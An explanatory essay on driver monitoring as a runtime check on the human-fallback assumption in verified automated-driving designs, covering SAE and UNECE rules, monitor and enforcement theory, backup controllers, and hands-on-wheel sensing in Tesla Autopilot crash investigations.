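# Driver and operator monitoring as a runtime check on the human fallback

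## The driver as fallback in a verified design

Driver monitoring uses sensors inside a moving vehicle to estimate whether the driver is present, awake and attentive. Engineers call the sensors and software together a driver monitoring system (DMS). Carmakers fit these systems both for ordinary driving, where a chime can alert a driver who has been looking at a phone, and for cars that do some of the driving themselves. Every new car and van in the EU has had to carry a distraction warning since 7 July 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) announced.

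In a car that does some of the driving, the monitor also checks the human fallback. For many such designs, engineers cannot show that the car is safe by itself, but they can show that it is safe as long as a person notices a problem or answers a request in time and then controls the vehicle adequately. The human-fallback assumption is that the person will do this.

### What Level 2 and Level 3 ask of the person

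The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere, with no driver needed). In a chart from SAE (2021), the instruction to the person in the driver's seat is "You must constantly supervise" at Level 2 and "When the feature requests, you must drive" at Level 3.

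In Level 2 assisted driving, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes the approval rules for such systems, and its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) leaves responsibility with the driver at all times. UNECE also acknowledges in the regulation that the system may fail to recognise some conditions and is not designed to handle every situation. A Level 2 car can therefore meet a situation it cannot handle and give no warning, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided.

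At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does the whole driving task within set conditions. The driver may look away but must resume control when the car issues a takeover request, which UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) calls a transition demand. The regulation covers cars that keep their lane by themselves at up to 130 km/h on motorway-type roads; its first version had a limit of 60 km/h. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a safe stop (formally, a minimal risk manoeuvre) to bring itself to a low-risk state. SAE's standard, J3016, also allows for this. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* lists "some automated fallback" at Level 3 among the points that a revision of the standard clarified.

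The newest rules also keep a role for the person. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the regulations, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* asks regulators to make the role of the "fallback user" transparent and not to underestimate the demands on people who must supervise.

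### What "verified" means

Testing examines some situations, chosen to be representative. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, and it covers every situation that can arise within a model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of a rule set for self-driving cars, draws the line in this way, and the words "within a model" matter. The proof has the form

*if the assumptions A hold, then the guarantee G holds.*

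G might be "the car does not collide". A contains the model's assumptions about the car (the brakes deliver a certain deceleration), the road (the sensors detect an obstacle from a certain distance) and, in the designs discussed here, the driver.

A verified design relies on a driver when the machine cannot secure the guarantee G alone. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), a survey of methods for constructing controllers automatically from a specification, describes this as fallback to a human. If the surroundings can behave in a way that would prevent any controller from keeping the guarantee, the controller asks a human operator to intervene. It must give the operator advance notice and make no unnecessary requests. On paper, this allows the design to meet a specification that no machine could meet alone, but the result now depends on an assumption about the operator.

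Someone then has to show that the assumption holds. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the standard two-step rule, which is to prove that one component satisfies a property G whenever an assumption A holds, and then to prove separately that the rest of the system satisfies A. In that work, the rest of the system included a camera-based neural network and its random surroundings, and a formal proof of the second step was infeasible. The second step is even harder for a human driver, who has no equivalent of a network's weights to inspect.

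Researchers can put a model of the driver into the proof. Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, did so for a multi-lane highway. They built the driver in ACT-R, a psychological theory of human cognition implemented as software, and reduced the result to a finite set of states with probabilities of moving between them. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, used a coarser model, in which the driver moves between being attentive, semi-attentive and inattentive at certain rates. From this model they generated a verified controller that decides when to sound alerts and when to slow the car. The rates for the controller's own actions are easy to obtain, because engineers can analyse how long its code takes to run.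 The rates at which a driver's attention lapses and recovers are, in their account, much harder to obtain, and have to be estimated from driver studies, experiments or recorded journeys. The proof is exact for the model, but it applies to real drivers only as far as these estimates are accurate.

### A lane closure

An engineer might state the driver assumption for a Level 3 car like this:

*After a takeover request, the driver controls the car within 10 seconds with probability at least p.*

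Suppose the car is travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) and cones close its lane ahead. Its sensors detect the closure from 400 metres away, and the car immediately issues a takeover request. In this simplified example, the car cannot change lanes by itself and holds its speed until the driver acts. For now, it also has no safe-stop function. The proof that it does not hit the cones is as follows.

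1. The request comes at 400 metres, by the assumption about the sensors.
2. Ten seconds later the car has covered 250 metres, so at least 150 metres remain when the driver takes control.
3. By then the driver is in control with probability at least p, by the assumption about the driver.
4. Braking at a moderate 4 m/s² from 25 m/s takes 25² / (2 × 4), or about 78 metres. A driver in control can stop with room to spare, or change lanes.

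The probability of a collision is therefore at most 1 − p for each closure. With p = 0.99, a fleet that meets 1,000 closures should expect no more than 10 collisions. Only step 3 involves the driver, and no calculation about brakes or sensors can replace it. If the true figure is 0.90, the theorem is still correct, but its premise is false, so the limit of 10 no longer applies and the fleet could have 100 collisions.

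Adding a safe stop changes what depends on the driver. Under UNECE's Regulation 157 the manoeuvre starts, at the earliest, 10 seconds after the request, and it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². The car in the example would then come to rest about 72 metres before the cones with no help from anyone. This works because the sensors had 400 metres to spare. Ten seconds of travel plus the braking distance comes to about 200 metres at 60 km/h, 328 metres at 90 km/h and 524 metres at 130 km/h. For an event that the car knows of in advance, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires a request early enough for the safe stop to finish in time. It classes road construction as an unplanned event, for which the request comes on detection, however late that is. If a lorry hides the cones until they are 240 metres off, a car that held 90 km/h would reach them before its safe stop was due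 to begin. (A real car may slow down during the request and must brake hard if a collision is imminent, so the example is harsher than the rules.)

The safe stop also doesn't help when the driver responds promptly but badly. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into an occupied lane has switched off the automation, and the safe stop with it. This driver responded "within 10 seconds" but did not meet the condition that the driver "controls" the vehicle.

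At Level 2 the same closure needs a different assumption, because there is no takeover request from which to time the driver's response. The driver has to notice the cones. If they are visible from 400 metres, the driver has to look up within about 13 seconds to be able to stop gently.

Researchers have done a good deal of work to measure p. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average time was 2.72 seconds, well under a ten-second limit. But the means of the individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the distributions have a long tail of slow drivers, on whom p depends. Reports on real cars from four manufacturers average 1.14 seconds, so simulator results may not carry over directly to the road. A designer also cannot achieve a high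 p just by asking the driver earlier. Liang and colleagues find that outcomes improve with spare time up to a point and then get worse, and a driver may take a very early request for a false alarm.

These figures also don't cover everything the assumption requires. The review measures takeover time only up to the driver's first conscious input, typically turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel, and the driver may need longer to drive well. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) models the minutes around a takeover at road works. In the model, driving performance drops just after the driver takes control and recovers after a short adjustment period, though there may be no drop if the driver had kept paying attention.

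### Why people doubt the assumption

Calinescu and colleagues write that people find it extremely difficult to stay attentive while overseeing automation, and they cite crashes involving both ordinary drivers of Level 2 cars and professional safety drivers testing more automated ones. Improving the machine may make this worse. According to the introduction to UNECE's Regulation 171, the better the system, the more likely drivers are to trust it always to work, and the less they supervise it over time. This is a problem for the proof because better software can lower p, even though it does not weaken the assumptions about brakes and sensors.

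### Monitoring as the remedy

When engineers can't prove an assumption in advance, the car can at least check it while driving. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) made it a design rule to look for assumptions that are sufficient for the guarantee and that the system can efficiently monitor while it runs. A runtime monitor is a component that reports whether a stated condition still holds as the system runs. In the scheme of *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016), engineers verify the system together with its assumptions at design time, a monitor compares those assumptions with actual conditions at runtime, and the system moves to a safe state if an assumption fails. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) likewise calls for keeping safety conclusions conditional on their assumptions and checking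 at runtime whether the critical assumptions remain valid.

Three kinds of runtime check monitor the driver. Hand sensors detect contact with the steering wheel or force on it. Cameras follow the eyes and head to estimate where the driver is looking. Sleepiness detectors look for signs such as long eye closures or deteriorating steering. All three estimate driver state, meaning what sensors can detect about the driver now. The assumption in the lane-closure proof is about readiness, the driver's capacity to take over successfully in the time available, which no sensor observes directly.

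Any such monitor makes two kinds of error, and two rates describe them. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the monitor detects. The false alarm rate is the share of attentive, fit driving that it wrongly flags. The following counts are invented, for 1,000 short stretches of driving:

| | Driver unfit or inattentive | Driver fit and attentive |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alarm | 40 | 95 |
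| Monitor stays silent | 10 | 855 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

Sensitivity here is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and the false alarm rate is 95 out of 950, or 10%. Because unfit driving is uncommon, 95 of the 135 alarms are still false. The driver may not take even the correct ones seriously. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) describes an assumption worth monitoring as one whose failures go together with safety failures. Inattention at the wheel fits that condition poorly, since most glances away from the road cause no harm.

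The counts also show how much a monitor might raise p. If we assume, generously, that a fit driver always takes over well and an unfit one never does, p is 0.95 without the monitor and 855/865, or just under 0.99, in the stretches where the monitor stays silent. That is a large improvement but still slightly below the value used in the lane-closure calculation. Whether checking the driver at runtime makes the proof's premise true again also depends on how good the sensors are, whether the car does something sensible in the other 135 stretches, and whether "fit and attentive" in the table means the same as "ready" in the proof. Handling those 135 stretches is a matter of enforcement as well as detection.

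## What a runtime monitor can and cannot enforce

Monitoring only reports on a running system, as when a car sounds an alarm or logs how often its driver looks away. *Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* defines enforcement as modifying the executions of a running system so that they satisfy a desired property, as when a car brakes because the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing. Assumption checking is a kind of monitoring that checks a premise of a proof about the system. A car does this when it checks whether its driver seems fit to take over, and it still needs a response for when the check fails.

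Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the role of an assumption as an implication:

*(the model satisfies the guarantee) and (the assumption holds for this car, here and now) ⇒ (the real car satisfies the guarantee).*

Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Assumptions about human behaviour were one of several types that each made up less than 6% of the total. Their survey left out research on how people interact with such systems, which may partly explain the low figure.

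### Halting a program before a violation

The theory of enforcement comes from computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked what a mechanism can enforce by watching a program's steps and terminating the program when it is about to break a rule. One of his examples is the rule that a program must not send a message after reading a file. The enforcer runs an automaton with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and checks each step against it before the program carries out the step. The first state allows every step, and reading a file moves the automaton to the second. The second state has no transition for sending a message, so if the program tries to send one, the enforcer terminates the program before the message leaves.

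Such an enforcer can use only the steps so far, not future steps or other possible runs. Schneider showed that this limits it to safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. A violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps, and no later step can undo it. "The driver never looks away for more than five seconds" is a safety property, because looking away for longer breaks the rule regardless of what the driver does next. "The driver eventually looks up" is not, because a driver who hasn't looked up yet may still do so later.

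The five-second rule is still not enforceable. Schneider's enforcer must be able to stop its target from taking further steps, and he gives the example of a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The enforcer can halt the program, but time keeps passing. If the limit were a number of program steps, halting the program would stop the count, and the rule would be enforceable. A car similarly cannot stop a long glance, because it does not control time or the driver's eyes.

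### Events that a car can only observe

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, made this limit part of the definition of enforceability. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the enforcer can prevent, and ones that it can only observe. Two of their example policies show the difference:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. This is enforceable. The enforcer cannot prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can block the login.
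- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. This is not enforceable. When three units have passed without a delivery, the rule is still intact, so the enforcer has no ground to intervene. The next tick of the clock breaks the rule, and the enforcer cannot block a tick.

The assumption from the lane closure, that the driver controls the car within 10 seconds of a takeover request, has the same form as the delivery policy. A rule that keeps automation unavailable for three minutes after a failed driver check has the same form as the login policy.

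| Event | What the car can do about it |
|---|---|
| Engaging the automation, braking, slowing down, sounding an alarm, starting a safe stop | Carry it out or hold it back |
| Time passing, cones coming into view, a hand leaving the wheel, eyes closing | Observe it but not prevent it |
| The driver ceasing to be ready | Neither prevent it nor observe it directly |

The bottom row has no counterpart in Basin and colleagues' scheme, where the enforcer sees every action. It is an example of a problem that *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) lists for runtime monitors in general, which is that sensor readings do not uniquely identify a system's state.

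Researchers have since designed enforcers that do more than halt. Some insert or suppress actions. Renard, Falcone and colleagues describe enforcers that buffer events and release them later so that the resulting sequence meets a timing rule. A car could use this to delay a lane change until the driver has looked at the road. It could not delay the lane closure, because an enforcer cannot delay or intercept an uncontrollable event. Earlier work had counted a policy on acquiring and releasing a protected resource as enforceable, but *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) finds that this holds only if every action between acquisition and release is controllable. The driver controls much of what happens between a takeover request and the takeover.

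An enforcer that can insert actions does allow the engineer to rescue the deadline by rewriting it:

*Within 10 seconds of a takeover request, either the driver controls the car or a safe stop has begun.*

If the driver has done nothing as the tenth second approaches, the car begins to stop. This rule is enforceable because it no longer includes any guarantee about what the driver will do.

A car can therefore enforce rules only on the machine. It can refuse to engage the automation unless the monitor's latest verdict is "ready", and it can start its response within, say, two seconds of a change in the verdict. It cannot fully enforce the rule "automation runs only while the driver appears ready", because it cannot stop the driver's eyes from closing, and the automation is already running when the verdict changes. Both enforceable rules concern the verdict, which is a value in the car's computer,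 and not the driver's actual condition.

A designer can always make a rule stricter. Schneider points out that enforcing a stronger policy also enforces any weaker one that follows from it, and that the strongest policy forbids everything. A car that never engages its automation would satisfy every rule in this section. Basin and colleagues exclude such solutions by requiring transparency, meaning that an enforcer must not stop a run that complies with the policy. Under a policy about the driver's real state, each of the 95 false alarms in the earlier table would violate transparency if it ended an automated drive.

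### Four premises in place of one

Enforcing a rule about the monitor's verdict protects the guarantee G only if the verdict and the response to it are connected to G. We can look for the connections the argument needs by trying to redo the lane-closure proof without the driver assumption A. The original proof showed that G holds if the driver is ready when needed. At any moment when the design needs the driver, a running monitor's latest verdict is either "ready" or "not ready".

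If the verdict is "ready", the original proof still works, but only if the driver really is ready. The verdict has to imply readiness.

If the verdict is "not ready", the car must respond in time. At 90 km/h, it must start braking 78 metres before the cones. If it detects them from 400 metres, it reaches that point 12.9 seconds later. Suppose the car may brake as soon as the verdict changes, and the driver falls asleep just as the cones come into range. A monitor that takes 10 seconds to recognise sleep leaves almost three seconds to spare. If a lorry hides the cones until they are 240 metres away, the car has only 6.5 seconds before it must brake, so the same monitor would recognise sleep too late.

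Once the response has begun, it has to keep G true with no help from the driver.

Engineers will have established all of this for particular drivers in particular conditions, perhaps before those drivers had lived with the system for long. But people react to being monitored. They may learn how little it takes to satisfy the sensor, or relax because something is watching over them, and the facts about verdicts, timing and response have to remain true when they do. A monitor can therefore replace A only if:

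1. its "ready" verdict implies that the driver is ready;
2. it detects a loss of readiness early enough for the car to respond;
3. the response keeps G true without the driver;
4. conditions 1 to 3 survive the driver's reaction to being monitored.

Together these are enough to secure G. Whenever the design needs the driver, either the monitor's verdict is "ready", in which case the driver is ready and the original proof applies, or the car has already begun a response that secures G without the driver.

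The argument no longer uses A, but it now depends on four conditions that need support. Condition 1 is about sensors and human attention. Condition 2 is about both engineering and people. Any monitor with a 10-second delay will miss a driver who falls asleep five seconds before the last safe braking point, so the condition requires that drivers lose readiness slowly or show signs beforehand. Condition 3 is mostly about the machine, and engineers can try to prove it as they would a claim about brakes. Condition 4 is about behaviour over months of use. Replacing A can still be worthwhile, because each condition is more specific than A and researchers can test them separately.

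The invented counts from the previous section show how the premises interact. Suppose a lane closure falls in each of the 1,000 stretches of driving, and the car responds by itself whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Without a monitor, the 50 unfit drivers hit the cones. With one, there are 10 collisions from missed cases, plus a share *f* of the 135 responses, where *f* is the probability that a response fails:

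*collisions = 10 + 135f.*

A perfect response gives 10 collisions, the same limit that the original proof gave for p = 0.99. If one response in ten fails, the figure rises to between 23 and 24. If more than about 30% fail, the monitored cars do worse than the unmonitored ones, because 95 of the responses replace a fit driver who would have coped. If the response is perfect but drivers relax and the number of unfit stretches doubles to 100, a monitor with the same 80% sensitivity misses 20 of them, and collisions double to 20.

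### Backup controllers

The Simplex architecture is a well-known engineering model for condition 3. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system in normal operation, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A switch passes control to the simple controller while the system is still in a state from which that controller can recover. The safety proof then has to cover only the simple controller and the switch. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a similar design for systems with learned components, in which monitors observe the deployed system and a verified safe controller can take over.

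Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a self-driving car needs such a backup because switching off its controller in traffic would itself be dangerous, whereas Schneider's enforcer can simply terminate a program. In their driving example, the backup has a more restricted specification than the main system and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings. The restriction matters because a car that could always drive on safely without its driver would need neither a driver nor a monitor. Stopping usually demands less of the machine than driving on, but it may also achieve less, since a car that stops in a live lane to avoid the cones may still be hit by the traffic behind it.

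In a standard Simplex design, the switch depends on quantities such as position and speed. The lane closure could be handled this way without monitoring the driver. The car would start its safe stop at the last point from which it can still stop gently, unless the driver had already acted. A driver monitor therefore adds little to the proof for hazards that the car recognises in time, except against a driver who takes over and then swerves. It adds more at Level 2, where the car may not recognise the hazard and so cannot calculate a last point. The response then has to begin before any hazard appears, based on the monitor's verdict alone. Condition 3 is also hardest to meet here, because a car that slows down in its lane may still hit cones it has not seen.

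Developers often have the system call a human instead. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed 34 practitioners about how their systems handle violations and errors. The most common answer was to notify a human operator (30%), followed by handing control to the operator (20%) and autonomous action (16%). Only 3% said that the system took control away from the operator. Calling a human makes sense when the machine has failed, but it is circular when the failed assumption is about the human. An alarm may well wake a drowsy driver, but the car then has to check whether it did, and it needs another response if it did not.

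### Assumptions that a car can monitor

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* has a design rule to prefer assumptions that a system can check as it runs. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) turns that rule into a worked-out method. An algorithm analyses the system to find out what it needs from its surroundings, and the engineer does not try to model the whole environment.

In Seshia's example, an autonomous car travels at 20 m/s beside a slow line of five cars, any of which might pull out. The car avoids a collision if the nearest one moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next at less than 0.5 m/s. The other three do not matter because they are beyond its braking distance. Its laser sensor can estimate sideways speed from a few samples, so the car can continually check that both speeds stay below these limits.

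Seshia sets two requirements that correspond closely to conditions 1 and 2. A car cannot monitor the real goal, never hitting any object, because it does not know of every object. He therefore replaces it with a goal that covers a short period and only the objects the car's sensors detect. The replacement is legitimate only if achieving it also achieves the real goal. He also requires that a broken assumption show up well before the guarantee fails. His method maps the ways the surroundings could force a failure and places the check at least a chosen number of steps ahead of each. In one of his examples, the car then hands control to a human driver with enough time to respond. Driver monitoring has to apply the same method to the driver, who is the fallback in that example.

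This is difficult because readiness has no measurable equivalent of sideways speed. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* says that designers may have to use a stronger assumption than the proof needs so that they can monitor it. That works when the stronger assumption implies the weaker one. But a driver can keep "eyes on the road for most of the last minute" while thinking about something else, so this requirement does not imply readiness, even if it is strict. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* shows how to derive the weakest sufficient assumption about a neural network and then check the network's outputs against it at runtime. At Level 3, a similar check on the driver would come too late for condition 2, because the relevant outputs are steering and braking, which appear only at the takeover.

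One way to gain time is to monitor predictions. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) combines a monitor of past events with one of possible continuations, in a setting where systems may predict up to 30 seconds ahead. A driver monitor built this way would have to forecast whether the driver will be ready ten seconds from now, and condition 2 would then include the accuracy of that forecast.

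Designers also have reasons to loosen a check. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) used a protective shield that normally works only while the car's surroundings behave as the verified model predicts. In early experiments, the simulated surroundings differed so much from the model that the shield would have been inactive in most situations, so the researchers kept only the most safety-critical parts of the check. Designers have a similar reason to loosen a driver monitor that raises too many alarms, but a looser threshold for "ready" makes condition 1 harder to satisfy.

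*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify, for each condition they monitor, the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. Authority is awkward to assign for a driver monitor because the obvious person to confirm that all is well is the driver, whose fitness is in doubt.

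### The driver in a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues place runtime checks in a wider framework for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee depends on the model's assumptions, so they want the relevant parts of the model to be open to audit or monitoring at runtime. They say a self-driving car, for example, should check whether its assumptions about operating conditions still hold and take backup action before a failure.

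They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the guarantee to hold for each one. If the set contains everything a fallback driver might do, it includes never responding, and only a car that needs no driver can pass. To get any benefit from the driver, the designer has to leave some behaviours out, and leaving out the driver who never responds is assumption A in another form. A monitor could justify the omission for as long as it reports "ready", provided that condition 1 holds.

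Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Repeated driver checks work similarly, since each "ready" verdict permits another short stretch of automation. Shorter stretches leave less time for the driver's state to change unnoticed, but they do not make each verdict more accurate.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give reasons to take condition 4 seriously. They note that a safety record from a million test miles may stop being valid if other road users get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them. They also discuss Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once it is made a target. They are concerned with AI systems that optimise a proxy for safety, but a driver who wants an alarm to stop can similarly try to satisfy a hand or gaze sensor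 instead of paying attention. Schneider required that the target be unable to interfere with its enforcer and that the enforcer's input match what the target does. A computer can isolate a program from the memory its enforcer uses, but a driver can reach both the steering wheel and the camera.

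## Hands-on-wheel detection

Many cars with driver assistance monitor the driver by detecting a hand on the steering wheel. A driver who has to take over will usually need the wheel at once, and most modern cars already measure the forces on it.

### Torque and capacitive sensing

A torque sensor measures the twisting force on the steering wheel. Power steering already uses this measurement to set the level of assistance, so a carmaker can add hand detection mostly in software. Hands rarely pull equally on both sides of the rim, and the car treats the small twist that results as a sign that someone is holding the wheel.

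The driver must twist the wheel hard enough for the sensor to register, but not so hard that the car treats it as a takeover. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), on the approval of steering equipment, caps the force needed to override a lane-keeping system at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Drivers can use too little force or too much. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, has used torque sensing for years. Tesla told the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that the weight of the driver's hands is often enough to register, but a light touch sometimes is not.

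A capacitive sensor detects the driver's hand through a conductive layer in the rim. Because the human body conducts electricity, a hand on the rim changes the layer's capacitance (its ability to store charge). The driver doesn't have to apply any force, so a relaxed grip on a straight road counts as contact. However, the sensor needs extra hardware in the wheel and has errors of its own.

| | False "present" | False "absent" |
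|---|---|---|
| Torque | A knee pushing the rim, a weight hanging from it, or a rutted road turning the wheel | A light or evenly balanced grip, especially on a straight road |
| Capacitive | A knee or forearm resting on the rim, or moisture on it | Thick gloves, an added wheel cover, or a grip on a part of the wheel with no sensor |

Some drivers attach devices to the steering wheel that imitate a hand. Software design can cause detection errors too. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Autopilot also counted using the turn signal, the cruise-control lever or any steering-wheel button as engagement, and restarted its hands-off timer each time.

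These systems wait before they warn because they sometimes read a driver's hands as absent when they are on the wheel. A torque-based system that sounded an alarm after every second without a detectable twist would constantly interrupt drivers who were holding the wheel lightly and watching the road. Designers therefore allow a grace period, but a driver who has let go also gets no warning during that time.

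### How long the car may wait

UN Regulation 79 limits this period for systems that keep a car in its lane. Manufacturers may choose the sensor, but they have to explain to the testing body how it detects that the driver is holding the wheel. All the times below are the latest allowed:

1. After 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, the car shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel.
2. After 30 seconds, at least part of the picture turns red and a warning sounds.
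3. Thirty seconds after the sound began, the system switches itself off. A different emergency sound then continues for at least five seconds, or until the driver holds the wheel again.

A stricter rule applies when the car changes lanes at the driver's command. The hands-off picture must appear within three seconds of the start of the procedure, and the car must abandon the lane change if it detects that the driver is not holding the wheel when the manoeuvre begins.

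In the lane-closure example, a car at 90 km/h detects the cones at 400 metres and must start braking 12.9 seconds later. If the driver lets go of the wheel just as the car detects the cones, the first visual warning may not appear for 15 seconds, when the cones are 25 metres away. The first audible warning would come after the collision. These timings therefore cannot satisfy condition 2, that the monitor detects a loss of readiness early enough for the car to respond. The warning sequence also ends by switching off the steering assistance, which leaves nobody steering if the driver is asleep.

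A driver can also comply with the timings while barely touching the wheel. Touching it for one second in every 16, or about 6% of the journey, is enough to avoid even the first picture warning.

The United States had no equivalent rule when the NTSB examined Autopilot. The version on the road in March 2018 waited three minutes before its first visual alert when the car was following another vehicle on a divided highway at more than 72 km/h. An audible alert followed 15 seconds later, and a second one 10 seconds after that. If the driver did not respond within another five seconds, the car switched on its hazard lights and slowed to a stop in its lane. A driver who received three audible alerts within an hour lost the use of the steering function until the car was restarted.

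### Mountain View, 2018

On 23 March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and into the paved triangle between the highway and a left-hand exit. About two seconds later, Autopilot no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated towards its set speed of 121 km/h. The car hit a damaged crash cushion at 114 km/h, killing the driver, who had neither braked nor steered. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had most likely distracted him.

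The car recorded what the hand monitor registered. The 34-second figure below comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, as cited by ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine. The other figures come from the final report.

| Period | Hands detected on the wheel | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All Autopilot use on the trip | 65.6% of the time | Two visual, one of which led to a sound |
| Last 15 minutes | Off several times for more than 10 seconds | None |
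| Last 60 seconds | 34 seconds, on three occasions | None |
| Last 6 seconds | Not at all | None |

When Autopilot began to steer out of the lane, 5.9 seconds before the impact, the monitor was far short of its three-minute limit, and the driver had complied with the monitor's rule for the previous quarter of an hour.

Tesla shortened the warning intervals in June 2018. The first visual alert now came after 60 seconds without detected hands at 40 km/h and after 10 seconds at 145 km/h, and the system warned at once if it lost track of the lane in certain conditions. The NTSB judged that this was still likely to be too slow to prevent most crashes. A car travelling at 145 km/h covers 400 metres in 10 seconds. The agency cited an earlier federal finding that drivers have less than three seconds to detect the danger and react in most crash events. A torque-based system can hardly use a grace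 period that short, because attentive drivers with a light grip would constantly trigger warnings.

The NTSB had investigated three other crashes with Autopilot active. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, and in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, cars drove under lorry trailers crossing the road, and the drivers of both cars died. In the Williston crash, the car had not detected the driver's hands for about 37 of the 37.5 minutes that Autopilot was on. In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a car hit a parked fire engine at 50 km/h. Fortune (2019) reported that the monitor had detected that driver's hands for 51 seconds of the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds (about 6%). After that crash, Tesla told Consumer Reports that it had adjusted the intervals between warnings, and that its own data showed drivers were safer with Autopilot than without assistance. That comparison covers the whole system,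 so it doesn't show whether the hand check contributes anything.

The NTSB concluded from the four crashes that steering torque is "an ineffective surrogate measure of driver engagement". One reason was the long grace periods, and the other was that driving is highly visual and a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver's attention is. A shorter timer would address only the first problem.

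### Hands on the wheel and no response

Better evidence on the second problem came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Its first investigation of Autopilot, closed in January 2017, found no defect. The NTSB criticised that investigation for describing the hands-on check without evaluating whether the alerts kept drivers engaged. NHTSA opened another investigation in August 2021 after a series of Autopilot crashes, many involving stationary emergency vehicles, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA22-002) in June 2022.

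By 2022, federal investigators of Tesla's Autopilot had data from 16 crashes. Fortune (2022) reported that in many of them, the drivers had their hands on the wheel as Tesla required and still did nothing to avoid the crash. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that, where onboard footage existed, the emergency vehicles or their crews were visible for an average of eight seconds before the impact. It also reports that in 11 crashes the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds, although the car had detected hands on the wheel in every case. Nine of those 11 cars had given no engagement alert before the final minute, and four gave none at all.

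These drivers had passed the check. A stricter timer would not have helped, since the timer starts only when the hands come off the wheel. Some readings may have been false, for instance because a knee was touching the wheel, but a false reading is also a failure of the monitor. Condition 1 requires that the driver be ready whenever the monitor gives a "ready" verdict, and these cases show that any monitor that relies on hands alone fails to meet it.

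Crash investigations do not show how often a hands-on-wheel monitor is wrong, because they leave out most of the occasions when a driver with hands on the wheel noticed a problem and dealt with it. The driver in the Mountain View crash had done so on two earlier mornings. Autopilot had steered left at what appeared to be the same place, and each time the car detected his hands and he corrected the steering within two seconds. Estimating the monitor's sensitivity would require counting such corrections as well as crashes.

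NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, EA22-002, in April 2024. It had examined 956 crashes reported up to August 2023, according to InsideEVs, and concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". InsideEVs counts 13 deaths linked to misuse, while Hope (2024), in *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, reports at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and described a trend of avoidable crashes involving visible hazards.

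### The recall and the query that followed

On 12 December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla filed recall 23V-838 for every model with Autopilot. In the filing, Tesla accepted that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with stricter attentiveness requirements. According to Teslarati, the update also suspended drivers from Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, if they repeatedly failed to show sustained responsibility for the driving.

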